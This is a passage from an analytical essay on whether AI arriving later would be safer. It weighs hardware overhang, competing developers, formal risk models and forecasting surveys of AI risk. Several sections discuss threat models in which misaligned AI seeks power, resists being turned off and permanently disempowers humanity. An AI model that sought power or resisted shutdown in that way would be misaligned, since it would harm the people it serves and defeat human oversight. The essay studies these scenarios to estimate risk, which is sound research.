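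The scenario assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, so a 64-fold increase makes research eight times as fast. The extra hardware can also make development safer. After a one-year wait, the laboratory could follow its original schedule with one eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the difference for safety research. But it would need a reason not to keep using half and move twice as fast, and a close competitor would give it an incentive to speed up.

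*Against "argument from overhang risk"* objects that slowing down directly leaves more time, while the later rebound is a side effect, and that side effects don't usually outweigh direct ones. This is a reasonable starting assumption for a pause of a few years. It is weaker for a wait of fifty years, because by then most of the early research may be irrelevant and there will be much more hardware.

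The size of the overhang also depends on what is holding AI back. Someone may expect AI in 2080 because she thinks it needs far more computing power than anyone can afford today. If she is right, it will arrive about when the hardware becomes affordable, with little spare hardware to run it. LeCun thinks that human-level AI requires a new design. If he is right and the design takes decades to find, a great deal of hardware will be ready to run it when it arrives.

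### More developers, and perhaps less careful ones

The same fall in costs lets more people build the system. Suppose it would cost $10 billion to train today if anyone knew how. If the price of computing halves every two years, training it will cost about $310 million in ten years. If better methods also halve the required computing every two years, the cost falls to about $10 million, which many companies and almost any government could afford. Bostrom describes an extreme case, in which a pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware and nobody can regulate it.

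More developers mean more chances for someone to lose control. If each has an independent 1% chance of losing control, the overall chance is about 3% with three developers and 39% with fifty. In practice, the chances wouldn't be independent, because developers copy each other's safety methods and mistakes.

An early arrival doesn't prevent this spread. If a few companies build dangerous AI in 2030, small groups may be able to build it in 2040. But the early start may give a few large developers time to find safeguards and strengthen defenses while only they have such systems. If dangerous AI arrives late, the first system and the fiftieth might appear in the same year, leaving little time for that work.

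A deliberate delay can also change who builds advanced AI first. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* discusses the worry that criticizing AI companies mostly discourages the most careful ones, so that reckless ones win. Bostrom adds that a national pause could push the work to less cooperative states, and that an exemption for national security could move it into the military, where outsiders would see less of it.

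A careful developer that slows down alone has little time before rivals catch up. Bostrom writes that it is unclear who is ahead and that any lead is a few months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

This danger applies much less if AI arrives late because it is difficult to build. Today's leading companies may not exist in 2080, but there's no particular reason to expect their successors to be more reckless.

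### Other catastrophes during the wait

A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might strike before powerful AI arrives. An estimate of AI risk counts only catastrophes that AI causes, so it would exclude these disasters, but they matter to whether a later arrival makes humanity safer overall. They could also raise c(t), the chance of catastrophe given arrival at date t, if the survivors had to manage powerful AI with weaker institutions and less trust between countries.

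Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compares the risk that builds up during the wait with the risk of launching. If m is the yearly chance of some other existential catastrophe, humanity's chance of surviving both a wait of t years and the launch is

S(t) = e^(−mt) × (1 − c(t)).

Waiting helps as long as the chance of a safe launch, 1 − c(t), grows each year by a larger percentage than m, the yearly chance that another catastrophe destroys humanity. Suppose the chance of a safe launch is 50% and rises by one percentage point a year, as McAleese guessed. That is a 2% improvement, so waiting becomes harmful only if m exceeds 2%. At that rate, humanity would have less than a one-in-four chance of surviving until 2100. Few people are that pessimistic, so this reason for hurrying is weak unless preparation is far less effective than McAleese thought. If a year of waiting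 raised the chance of a safe launch by only 0.05 percentage points, a yearly risk of 0.1% would cancel the gain.

Weaker AI may make the wait more dangerous. Bostrom suggests that systems just short of AGI could spread the ability to make new bioweapons, enable vast swarms of autonomous drones, or raise the stakes between rival countries enough to start a major war. More powerful AI, if people could control it, might help prevent some of this. So a slow final stretch before AGI could be riskier per year than the decades before it, although safety research is also likely to be most useful then.

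### The case for an early, gradual start

In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for starting early in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He preferred a gradual transition because it would give people and institutions time to understand AI and put rules in place, and he wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. He also wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", a passage readers debated in *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* on LessWrong. Takeoff is the move from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. Altman thought an early start would slow takeoff, because there would be less of an overhang, and would make it easier for developers to coordinate.

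Someone can agree that gradual progress is safer but reject the early date because they doubt that starting early makes progress more gradual. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that companies in 2023 could still increase their spending on computing enormously, so the overhang was already large. Another thought Altman was imagining a halt of about ten years, after which chips would be so good that a small project could build AGI. Altman's argument works better for such a halt than for decades of ordinary research.

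*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* also gives little support to raising investment early. In the model, if investment would reach its maximum before takeoff anyway, as it might with long timelines, raising it sooner doesn't change the top speed of takeoff. If investment hasn't reached its maximum, raising it makes takeoff significantly faster.

*Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a simpler objection to Altman's own plans, which is that someone worried about an overhang shouldn't be trying to get more AI chips made. One possible defense is that more chips make takeoff start earlier and so last longer. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, a commenter replied that this works only if the end date of takeoff is fixed, and that it isn't. Others said that OpenAI had made coordination harder by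 releasing ChatGPT and speeding up the race.

Since then, companies have used up much of their room to increase spending. Parekh (2026), in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*, puts AI investment at 3.6% of US GDP, compared with 2.2% for the railroads at their peak. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) report in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* that the research firm Gartner expects $7 trillion of infrastructure spending through 2030 but only $3.6 trillion in related revenue. Lenders have become more cautious, and Parekh reports that new AI debt fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September.

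This partly supports Altman. Companies can't repeat the past few years' jump in spending many more times, so one source of sudden progress is running out. The chips aren't idle either. Xu reports in *数据中心建设延期潮，谁会受伤、谁将受益？* ("Who will be hurt and who will benefit from the wave of data center delays?") that, according to the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, demand for computing far exceeds supply.

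But chips already in use can be part of an overhang, because their owners can switch them to other work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* describes a scenario in which a laboratory uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers and 50% for research on stronger models. Moving all of the customers' share to research would make that research only about 40% faster. A new method that got far more out of every chip would be more dangerous, and the build-out has greatly increased the number of chips that could run it. The early start has therefore reduced the overhang from unspent money but increased the one from undiscovered ideas, and it hasn't given careful developers a long lead.

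### Two formal models

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask whether faster technological progress in general makes an existential catastrophe more likely. Let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the yearly hazard at that level, and Ȧ the speed at which technology advances. The total hazard is

X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA,

and the chance of surviving is e^(−X). If humanity spends twenty years at levels of technology that carry a hazard of 0.5% a year, those years add 0.1 to X, or about a 10% chance of catastrophe. If it gets through the same levels in ten years, they add half as much. Stopping forever at a dangerous level makes catastrophe certain in the end.

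This result depends on the assumption that danger comes from having a technology, not from developing it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider danger proportional to Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of development. If policy doesn't respond, faster development then lowers the total danger when ζ is below 1, makes no difference when ζ is 1, and raises it when ζ is above 1. For example, ζ would be above 1 if laboratories skipped tests to go faster, so that doubling their speed more than doubled the yearly danger. In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".

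Their argument also requires everything that affects risk, including safety, to speed up together. They give a counterexample in which technology always adds danger and safety improves only as time passes. In that case, speeding up technology can reduce the chance of long-run survival from a positive number to zero. People who rely on preparation time believe something close to this about AI, since they think courts, legislatures and multi-year experiments won't move ten times faster because AI does.

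A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* doubted that hurrying through the dangerous period makes sense if AGI raises the peak risk enough. In the basic model, hurrying still makes sense, because a higher peak is a reason to spend less time there. But the model has no end date, and for someone who cares about survival to 2100, staying well short of the peak until then could be much safer than crossing it quickly.

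Bostrom asks a narrower question, which is when to launch superintelligence for the sake of people alive today. In his basic model, the risk of a fatal launch starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r as safety research advances. People die at a yearly rate m₀ of 1/40 before the launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful one, because the AI cures aging and disease. The wait that gives them the most expected years of life is

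t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If research cuts it by a tenth each year, the best wait is about nine years, and the remaining risk is 19%. If research halves it each year, the best wait is about four years. If research cuts it by only 1% each year, the formula recommends launching at once, with a 50% chance of killing everyone, because people would die of other causes faster than the launch became safer.

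The statistician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says the model doesn't settle the best policy, and he left an analysis aimed at minimizing existential risk for future work. Most important for premise 4, the model assumes that c(t) falls. In the model, waiting does harm because people keep dying of ordinary causes, not because a later launch is more dangerous. Someone could accept every number in the model and still expect AI to be safest if it came in 2100.

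### Three possible shapes for c(t)

The table gives an invented example of each shape. In the falling case, preparation halves the risk every ten years. The last column adds a danger from cheap hardware and many developers. This added danger starts at 1 percentage point in 2030 and doubles every twenty years.

| Arrival date | Falling | Flat | Falling, then rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2030** | 20% | 5% | 21% |
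| **2050** | 5% | 5% | 7% |
| **2070** | 1.3% | 5% | 5.3% |
| **2090** | 0.3% | 5% | 8.3% |

If c(t) falls throughout, as it does in elifland's forecast, a late date is a good reason for optimism, and that optimism should fade as the date moves closer. If c(t) is flat, because preparation doesn't work or because new dangers cancel its benefits, only the horizon effect remains.

If c(t) falls and then rises, someone who expects AI in 2090 may be expecting more time than is safest. Learning that it will come in 2050 should make her slightly more confident of control, since her c(t) drops from 8.3% to 7%. Learning that it will come in 2030 should alarm her almost as much as it would if c(t) only fell, because neither preparation nor the dangers of waiting will have had time to grow by then.

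The early fall in c(t) has better support than the later rise. A few more years allow more rounds of research and at least one more attempt at a law, while hardware and the number of developers need longer to change the situation completely. Whether c(t) rises after that depends mostly on what delays the AI. If the obstacle is computing power, there will be little spare hardware and few developers able to afford it at first, so c(t) may keep falling for a long time. If the obstacle is a missing idea, c(t) could rise again after a few decades. An optimist who expects a late breakthrough needs some reason to think that people will control the hardware it runs on.

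## What forecasts and surveys show about dates and risk

Many researchers have asked people when powerful AI will arrive or how dangerous it will be, but very few have asked how the danger would change if the same AI arrived at a different date. Most of the evidence on preparation time is therefore indirect, from studies that assume an arrival date, extend the horizon, or compare people who expect AI early with people who expect it late. The results of each method reflect a different mix of the horizon effect, the preparation effect and common causes.

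### Assuming that AGI arrives by 2070

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the chances of various disasters. From June to October they worked in teams, argued with each other and revised their numbers. Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so on long-range questions the organizers rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts.

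In a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, participants assumed that AGI had arisen by 2070 and estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. The tournament itself had no question about AI risk for a given arrival date. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labor, or an equally profound transformation. The table shows the medians Hadshar reports for 78 superforecasters and just over 20 AI experts, with the ratio and difference between the groups.

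| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extinction from AI by 2100** | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 | 1.8 points |
| **Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070** | 1% | 6% | 6 | 5 points |
| **Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070** | 3% | 7% | 2.3 | 4 points |

The groups still disagreed widely about risk when everyone assumed AGI by 2070. The ratio between their estimates fell only from about 9 to 6, and the gap in percentage points almost tripled. This suggests that dates were not the main source of their disagreement.

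The same survey asked how likely AGI was by 2070, and Hadshar gives medians of 13% for the superforecasters and 20% for the AI experts. We can estimate from these numbers that most of the disagreement about risk would remain if either group adopted the other's forecast for AGI. A superforecaster who gives a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, a 1% risk if it comes by then and a 0.225% risk overall must put the risk at about 0.11% if it doesn't. If she adopted the experts' 20% and kept her other two numbers, her overall risk would rise to only 0.29%. An expert's numbers imply a 1% risk without AGI by 2070, and adopting the superforecasters' 13% would lower his overall risk from 2% to about 1.7%.

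But the assumption that AGI arrives "by 2070" leaves the date open. An expert might picture AGI in 2040 and a superforecaster might picture it in 2068, which would allow 28 more years to prepare. Some of the remaining sixfold difference could come from superforecasters expecting more time to prepare.

A bigger problem is that the follow-up question asked about human extinction without saying that AI had to cause it. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes by 2100 was already 1%, the same as their answer when they assumed AGI. Hadshar treats the follow-up answers as estimates of AI risk, and many participants probably did too, since the question was about AGI. But participants who took the question literally may not have raised their estimates at all when they assumed AGI.

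Comparing medians from separate questions can also mislead, because they may come from different forecasters. Suppose three forecasters put the risk at 0.1%, 0.2% and 5%, and raise those estimates to 4%, 0.3% and 6% if they assume AGI by 2070. The median rises twentyfold, from 0.2% to 4%, although only the first forecaster changed her estimate much. The calculations above combine medians as if one person held every median view.

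Forecasts also depend heavily on how AGI is defined. In the tournament itself, about 30 superforecasters gave a median chance of 21% that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed, and 75% by 2100. Their median date for an AI system that could pass a demanding set of tests, including a two-hour Turing test, was 2060. The 13% chance by 2070 was for AI that could replace all human labor. A superforecaster could therefore expect what many people would call AGI well before 2070 and still be counted as a skeptic for giving the stricter definition a low chance by that date.

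### How long after AGI the danger lasts

The last row of the table fits the horizon effect best. When the horizon moves from 2100 to 2200, the superforecasters' risk estimate triples, while the experts' estimate rises by only a sixth. In a world with AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimates imply that two thirds of the risk comes after 2100. The superforecasters seem to expect that a catastrophe would usually happen more than thirty years after AGI.

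If AGI arrives in 2070, the superforecasters' estimate of the risk is about 0.3 percentage points per decade until 2100 and 0.2 points per decade over the following century. The experts' estimate drops from 2 points per decade to 0.1. The superforecasters, whose estimates are lower, therefore show less sign of expecting people to get much better at controlling AI once they have it. The steep drop in the experts' estimate could mean that they expect people to learn quickly, or that they think any catastrophe would come soon after AGI.

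None of these numbers isolates the preparation effect. The superforecasters put the risk by 2100 about nine times lower if AGI hasn't arrived by 2070, and the experts put it about six times lower. Better preparation would produce a drop like that, but so would the 2100 cutoff, because AGI that arrives after 2070 has less than thirty years to cause a catastrophe before 2100 and may not arrive by then at all. To separate the two effects, the organizers would have needed to ask about the risk from AGI arriving in 2040 and in 2090, over the same number of years after each arrival.

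Hadshar's summary of the participants' written reasons lists 13 main arguments for a low risk. Three are that advanced AI may not arrive in time, for example because current methods will stop improving. Two are about preparation, namely that AI safety is a growing field and that regulation will reduce the risk. The other eight mostly don't depend on a date. They include the arguments that killing everyone would be extremely hard, since millions of people live in remote places, and that AI would have no ill intent. Preparation wasn't the teams' main theme, though counting arguments doesn't show how much weight anyone gave them.

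At least one team argued that preparation was going badly. It cited a separate contest in which forecasters underestimated AI's progress on most benchmarks but overestimated its progress on the only one related to safety.

The experts weren't a random sample of their field. A commenter on Hadshar's post noted that 42% of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, where AI risk is a common topic, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Other commenters who had taken part complained many of their teammates made little effort.

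### Superforecasters who expect powerful AI by 2070

A second group of superforecasters estimated the date and the difficulty of control as separate steps. A report by Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, divides the argument for AI risk into six premises, each about what happens by 2070. The forecasting company Good Judgment recruited superforecasters to review it. Twenty-one of them worked alone in September 2022. They then debated the premises as a team, joined by others, and made their last updates in May 2023. Each premise in the table assumes that the ones above it are true.

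| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| **People can build and afford highly capable AI that plans and understands its situation** | 65% | 80% |
| **They have strong incentives to build it** | 80% | 90% |
| **Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive** | 40% | 58% |
| **Misaligned systems seek power and do very large damage** | 65% | 25% |
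| **They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity** | 40% | 5% |
| **This is an existential catastrophe** | 95% | 40% |
| **Overall estimate** | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith did to AI of this kind existing by 2070 and to it being hard to align. The first three premises multiply to 42% for them and 21% for him. Their lower estimate of risk comes entirely from the last three premises, which multiply to 0.5% for them and 25% for him. They expected people to stop the AI from taking over even if it was hard to align.

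The superforecasters' median answers to the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their median overall estimate was 1%. Multiplying the medians leaves out people who gave high answers to several premises at once, while the median overall estimate includes them.

Even here, the date may lower the probability of the later premises. If the AI arrives in 2065, it has only five years to do enormous damage and disempower humanity before the 2070 horizon. Answers to Good Judgment's extra questions suggest that this time limit matters. The superforecasters gave AGI a 12% chance of existing by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. They gave a 6% chance that, if AGI existed by 2070, loss of control over it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200.

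If every catastrophe in their 1% estimate involves AGI that arrives by 2070, which they gave a 40% chance, their risk by 2070 given AGI would be 2.5%. The other 3.5 points of the 6% would come after 2070, though the change in wording may explain part of the difference. This again looks like a horizon effect, with much of the risk coming more than a few years after AGI arrives.

Good Judgment also published each reviewer's first-round answers. Seven of the 21 gave the timeline premise a probability of 35% or less, and all seven put the overall risk at 0.5% or less. The other 14 gave the premise at least 60%. Of these, five put the overall risk at 5% or more, eight put it below 1%, and one gave two answers, 20% and about zero. So all the reviewers who doubted the timeline gave low risk estimates, but so did most of those who accepted it.

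Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because the risk estimate multiplies the premises' probabilities together, so a low first probability makes the result low. The later premises allow a better comparison because they assume that the AI can be built by 2070. The two groups gave similar median answers on the difficulty of alignment (about 50%) and on disempowerment (10% for the seven doubters and 13.5% for the rest). But the doubters gave a median chance of 5% that misaligned systems would do very large damage, compared with 39% for the others.

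That difference could be a preparation effect, if the doubters imagined the AI arriving in the 2060s after decades of safety work. It could come from the horizon, if they imagined the AI arriving too late to do much damage by 2070. Both answers could also come from a belief that the world changes slowly, as Clara's do. With only seven doubters, the difference could also be chance.

### Skeptics who react to delay but not to research

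The project that Rosenberg and colleagues ran in April and May 2023 gives a more direct test. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Yet the skeptics put the chance of existential catastrophe by then at 0.12%, while the concerned group put it at 20%. Disagreement about whether such AI will arrive this century explains none of this gap, because dividing each group's risk estimate by its chance of powerful AI leaves the concerned group's risk about 170 times higher, almost exactly the same ratio as before the division.

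The groups disagreed about how long such AI would take to displace humans. The skeptics expected it to take several centuries, which the Forecasting Research Institute lists as a question for future research. The skeptics' low risk estimate could reflect either that long wait, through the horizon effect, or confidence that AI can be controlled.

The participants also said how events before 2030 would change their risk estimates, and two of those events help separate the effect of preparation from that of the horizon. One was a theoretical solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about the problem agreed should work. This would be an extraordinary success for early research. It would cut the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 2% but wouldn't change the median skeptic's.

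The other event was a fall in yearly corporate investment in AI to a quarter of its 2021 level or less, which would halve the median skeptic's estimate from 0.1% to 0.05%. Rosenberg and colleagues explain that many skeptics expected AI to become very powerful eventually, so a slowdown would make them more confident that nobody would build seriously threatening AI before 2100. This is the horizon effect, because the skeptics' estimates responded to a delay in AI but not to better preparation for aligning it.

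This is the best evidence in any of these studies that low estimates don't depend much on alignment research, but it has weaknesses. The concerned group would have chosen the experts who decided whether alignment was solved, and the skeptics didn't trust that group's judgment. Participants spent only about ten minutes on most questions of this kind. The median skeptic would also have lowered their estimate only from 0.1% to 0.09% after an enforced international pause of at least six months, so at least one kind of delay had little effect on the skeptics too.

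The skeptics relied more on how people would respond to danger. One participant summed up their case as "Dangers will be apparent before they reach critical levels and can be addressed then". A skeptic called James thought that AI experts underestimated how many safeguards society would put in place. The median skeptic also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, for reasons such as a coordinated decision or high costs. The concerned group gave this a 4% chance.

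These are hopes about laws and institutions, as in premise 3, and they depend on having some time between the first warning and the worst danger, but not obviously on the warning coming late. Someone who trusts people to react could be as confident about AI in 2035 as about AI in 2085, if it became dangerous gradually.

Two of the skeptics saw the length of time until 2100 as a reason for more worry. One raised his estimate from 0.05% to 0.07%, partly because nearly 77 years was a long time to forecast with certainty. The other went from 0.1% to 0.12%, citing uncertainty about how AI would develop over the same period.

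One question came close to testing how the early arrival of very capable AI would affect risk estimates. Participants estimated the risk of catastrophe if world output grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, which would probably require such AI. The median skeptic gave such growth a 2% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 43%. Five skeptics said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe, two said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. In the concerned group, five would raise their estimates and six would lower them.

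If preparation time were the main consideration, such an early boom should have made nearly everyone more worried. But the boom would also be evidence about whether people can control AI. Stella, a concerned participant, noted that the question excluded production by AI outside human control. She reasoned that people who had achieved such growth must have found a way to control very powerful systems, and put the risk at 1% with the boom and about 20% without it. Her answer shows that a forecaster can infer a lot from an event besides its date, so the fixed-ability test has to rule out such inferences.

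### Estimates of what more time or research is worth

Eli Lifland published one of the few forecasts that estimate risk separately for different AGI arrival dates. He divided the future into five periods and, for each, estimated the chance that AGI would arrive then and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it did.

| AGI arrives | Chance of arrival | Chance of catastrophe | Contribution to total risk |
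|---|---|---|---|
| **Before 2025** | 1% | 65% | 0.65 points |
| **2025–2030** | 8% | 60% | 4.8 points |
| **2030–2040** | 28% | 55% | 15.4 points |
| **2040–2060** | 25% | 50% | 12.5 points |
| **After 2060** | 38% | 45% | 17.1 points |

The contributions add up to about 50%. The forecast has no end date, so the horizon effect can't explain why the risk falls. If Lifland became certain that AGI would arrive between 2025 and 2030, his total would rise by about ten points, to 60%. He concluded that "timelines matter a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount".

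He reached these numbers by imagining three ways to succeed. He gave 10% to alignment turning out to be fairly easy, in which case the date hardly matters. He gave 20% to success mainly through hard technical work. A later date helps there by letting the field grow, although it might leave less time to study strong systems. He gave the last 20% to technical work combined with a coordinated slowdown. He was unsure whether a later date would help in that case, because the leading companies might by then care less about safety, but he expected more warning incidents along the way and guessed that the overall effect was slightly positive.

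Lifland didn't hold the rest of the world fixed, so his forecast combines the effect of preparation with some of the dangers of waiting, and possibly with a common cause of both the date and the risk. He also didn't define AGI. Readers could enter their own estimates, and the answers to the question he answered with 65% ranged from 3% to at least 70%. These answers differed far more than Lifland's own estimates did across dates.

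He also has a high estimate of the risk, so his forecast shows that someone can believe more time to prepare lowers the risk and still be very worried. It doesn't show whether preparation explains why other people have low estimates.

The most generous assumption about preparation time appears in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021), which reports a survey from May 2021. Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent it to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at organizations including OpenAI, DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity hadn't done enough technical AI safety research. The median answer was 20% and the mean about 30%.

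He explained "enough" by describing a world in which ten thousand top researchers, running as simulated minds, collaborate on safety for 200 subjective years before AGI arrives, with nothing else changed. That amounts to two million researcher-years. People can therefore answer the question by estimating how much risk this much preparation would remove, even if they don't expect AGI to arrive late.

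McAleese's guess about the value of research amounted to three percentage points of risk removed for each doubling of total work. The median implies a similar value if the field would otherwise have done 10,000 researcher-years of work before AGI. Two million is 200 times as much, or about 7.6 doublings, so removing 20 percentage points of risk works out to about 2.6 points per doubling. The 10,000 is only a supposition, and with a starting amount of 1,000 the result would be about 1.8.

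Bensinger also asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30%, ten points higher. Several respondents valued preparation but explained why technical research alone might not remove all of the danger. One thought that whoever built the AI might apply a known solution badly or not at all, that a safe system might not be able to compete, or that alignment might be impossible. Another was much more optimistic if the ten thousand researchers built the AI themselves than if they handed a blueprint to someone else.

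Everyone in the survey worked on AI risk, so it can't show how skeptics would answer. About a fifth of those who gave an affiliation worked at MIRI, and fewer than half of the people contacted replied. The survey suggests that concerned researchers expect preparation to reduce risk a lot, unlike the skeptics whose estimates wouldn't have changed if someone had solved alignment.

A separate 2021 survey by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett measured the horizon effect more directly. Among 75 researchers, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10% with no time limit and 5% within the next 50 years. The means were 23% and 12%. The 50-year limit alone lowered both the median and the mean by about half.

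### The correlation among AI safety leaders

Researchers can compare people who expect different dates instead of asking one person about several dates. A February 2026 survey did this with people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields. The 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, was 2033.

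People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25. Differences in dates therefore account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates (the correlation squared). Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.48 to just above zero, so the survey doesn't quite rule out zero correlation.

Even if dates and risk estimates are only weakly correlated, the difference in estimated risk per year can be large. The middle half of the respondents' dates fell between 2031 and 2036, which suggests a standard deviation of about four years, and the standard deviation of their risk estimates was 24 percentage points. A correlation of −0.25 would then mean that risk estimates were about 1.5 points lower for each year later the date was, slightly more than McAleese's guess of one point per year. Dates explain little of the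 variation partly because these respondents mostly agreed about dates but disagreed widely about other things that affect risk, with risk estimates from 5% to 95%.

The survey provides little evidence about the horizon effect. All the respondents gave dates between 2027 and 2045, so hardly any of them gave a low risk estimate because they expected AGI after 2100. This makes the survey more useful for studying the effect of expected preparation time, but the correlation could also come from general pessimism, as Heninger suspects, or from beliefs about how quickly AI improves that affect both the dates and the risk estimates. To distinguish these explanations, the organizers could have asked each respondent to estimate the risk for AGI in 2030 and again for AGI in 2045.

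Respondents who expected AGI by 2032 also leaned towards putting more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards putting in less. If the second group was counting on preparation, it apparently expected enough of it without extra money. But the question was ambiguous, because respondents may have thought misalignment was important and still wanted to move resources to other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

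Most of these people had already decided to work on existential risk, and one commenter complained that the organizers had selected people with similar views. Timeline skeptics are rare in such a group, so the correlation may be quite different among AI researchers in general.

### What AI researchers say about dates and control

In 2022, a team led by Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, most of whom didn't work on safety. The interviewers asked when AGI might arrive, then presented arguments that it could be hard to align. About three quarters thought something like AGI would arrive eventually, though some expected it to take a very long time.

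One of the most common replies to the alignment argument was that people would solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI. This reply might depend on having enough time, since a researcher who expects AGI in a hundred years could reasonably assume that thousands of engineers will have fixed the problem by then. But it might also mean that no company can build a working AGI without solving alignment, in which case the date doesn't matter. An interviewer could find out which a researcher meant by asking whether she would say the same if AGI arrived in five years.

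Researchers who accepted the arguments about alignment were also more likely to think that AGI would eventually arrive. This finding compares people who expect AGI with people who don't, so it doesn't show whether those who expect it sooner worry more. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible may reject an argument about aligning it without thinking much about control.

In Field's more recent survey, 42% of experts thought AGI was too far away to worry about, and 35% thought people could always turn off badly behaved AI. All, some or none of the second group may also have held the first belief. If the two beliefs were unrelated, about 15% of the experts would have held both. A much larger overlap would suggest that the two beliefs tend to go together, though it wouldn't show that one caused the other.

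Some experts thought AGI was far away but didn't dismiss the danger. In the same survey, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 42% and 78% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. They may have had nearer dangers in mind, such as people using AI to make weapons, or they may have thought a few specialists should prepare while everyone else did other work.

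Many of the experts may not have had a worked-out view of AI risk that a change in dates could affect. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as avoiding being turned off. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas like this. An expert who has never considered why an AI system might resist being turned off could trust the off switch without relying on preparation time or an argument about how AI works.

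Field found that experts who wanted AGI sooner were more confident that people could turn it off, but the date someone wants AGI can differ from the date they expect it. A researcher might want AGI next year because it could cure diseases, expect it in 2070, and believe that people could safely turn it off at either date. Another might expect it in 2030 but want it in 2070 so that there is time to prepare. The second researcher more clearly believes that preparation time matters, yet her risk estimate may well be high because she doesn't expect to get the extra forty years she wants.

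## Whether risk estimates rose as timelines shortened

Since 2022, many people have come to expect powerful AI sooner. This shift is a test of how much their risk estimates depended on preparation time. Someone like Anna, who thinks AI would be more dangerous if it came early, should have become more worried. Someone like Ben, who gives the same chance of catastrophe for every arrival date, should have raised his estimate only if it covers the risk up to a fixed year, because he now thinks AI is more likely to arrive by then. Questions with no end date are the most useful for this test because the horizon effect can't change the answers.

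### AI researchers in 2022 and 2023

The organization AI Impacts repeatedly surveys researchers who publish in leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023 with answers from a round about fourteen months earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two rounds. In the survey, high-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

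| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **50% chance of high-level machine intelligence** | 2060 | 2047 |
| **50% chance that machines can do every occupation** | 2164 | 2116 |
| **AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment** | median 5%, mean 15.7% | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| **Failure to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment** | median 10%, mean 20.5% | median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| **Extremely bad long-run outcome, given high-level machine intelligence** | median 5%, mean 14% | median 5%, mean 9% |

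None of these risk questions has an end date, and none of their medians moved. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence, however, became 13 years earlier, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. In the 2025 journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues tested this shift on part of the sample and found it too large to be due to chance.

McAleese guesses that each year of research removes one percentage point of risk, so that AI arriving in 2060 has a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe and AI arriving in 2047 has a 25% chance. Researchers who shared his view of preparation should have roughly doubled their risk estimates as timelines shortened. The mean estimates make a doubling very unlikely. On the general extinction question, the mean rose by half a point, and the sample sizes imply a margin of error of about four points either way.

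A smaller preparation effect could still exist. In Lifland's forecast, AGI between 2040 and 2060 is only about a tenth more dangerous than AGI after 2060. A change of that size would raise an answer of 5% to 5.5%, which might not show up in the responses because respondents tend to pick round numbers.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and its *FAQ* describes the results as "coming soon". An April 2026 review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, still cited the 2047 date from 2023.

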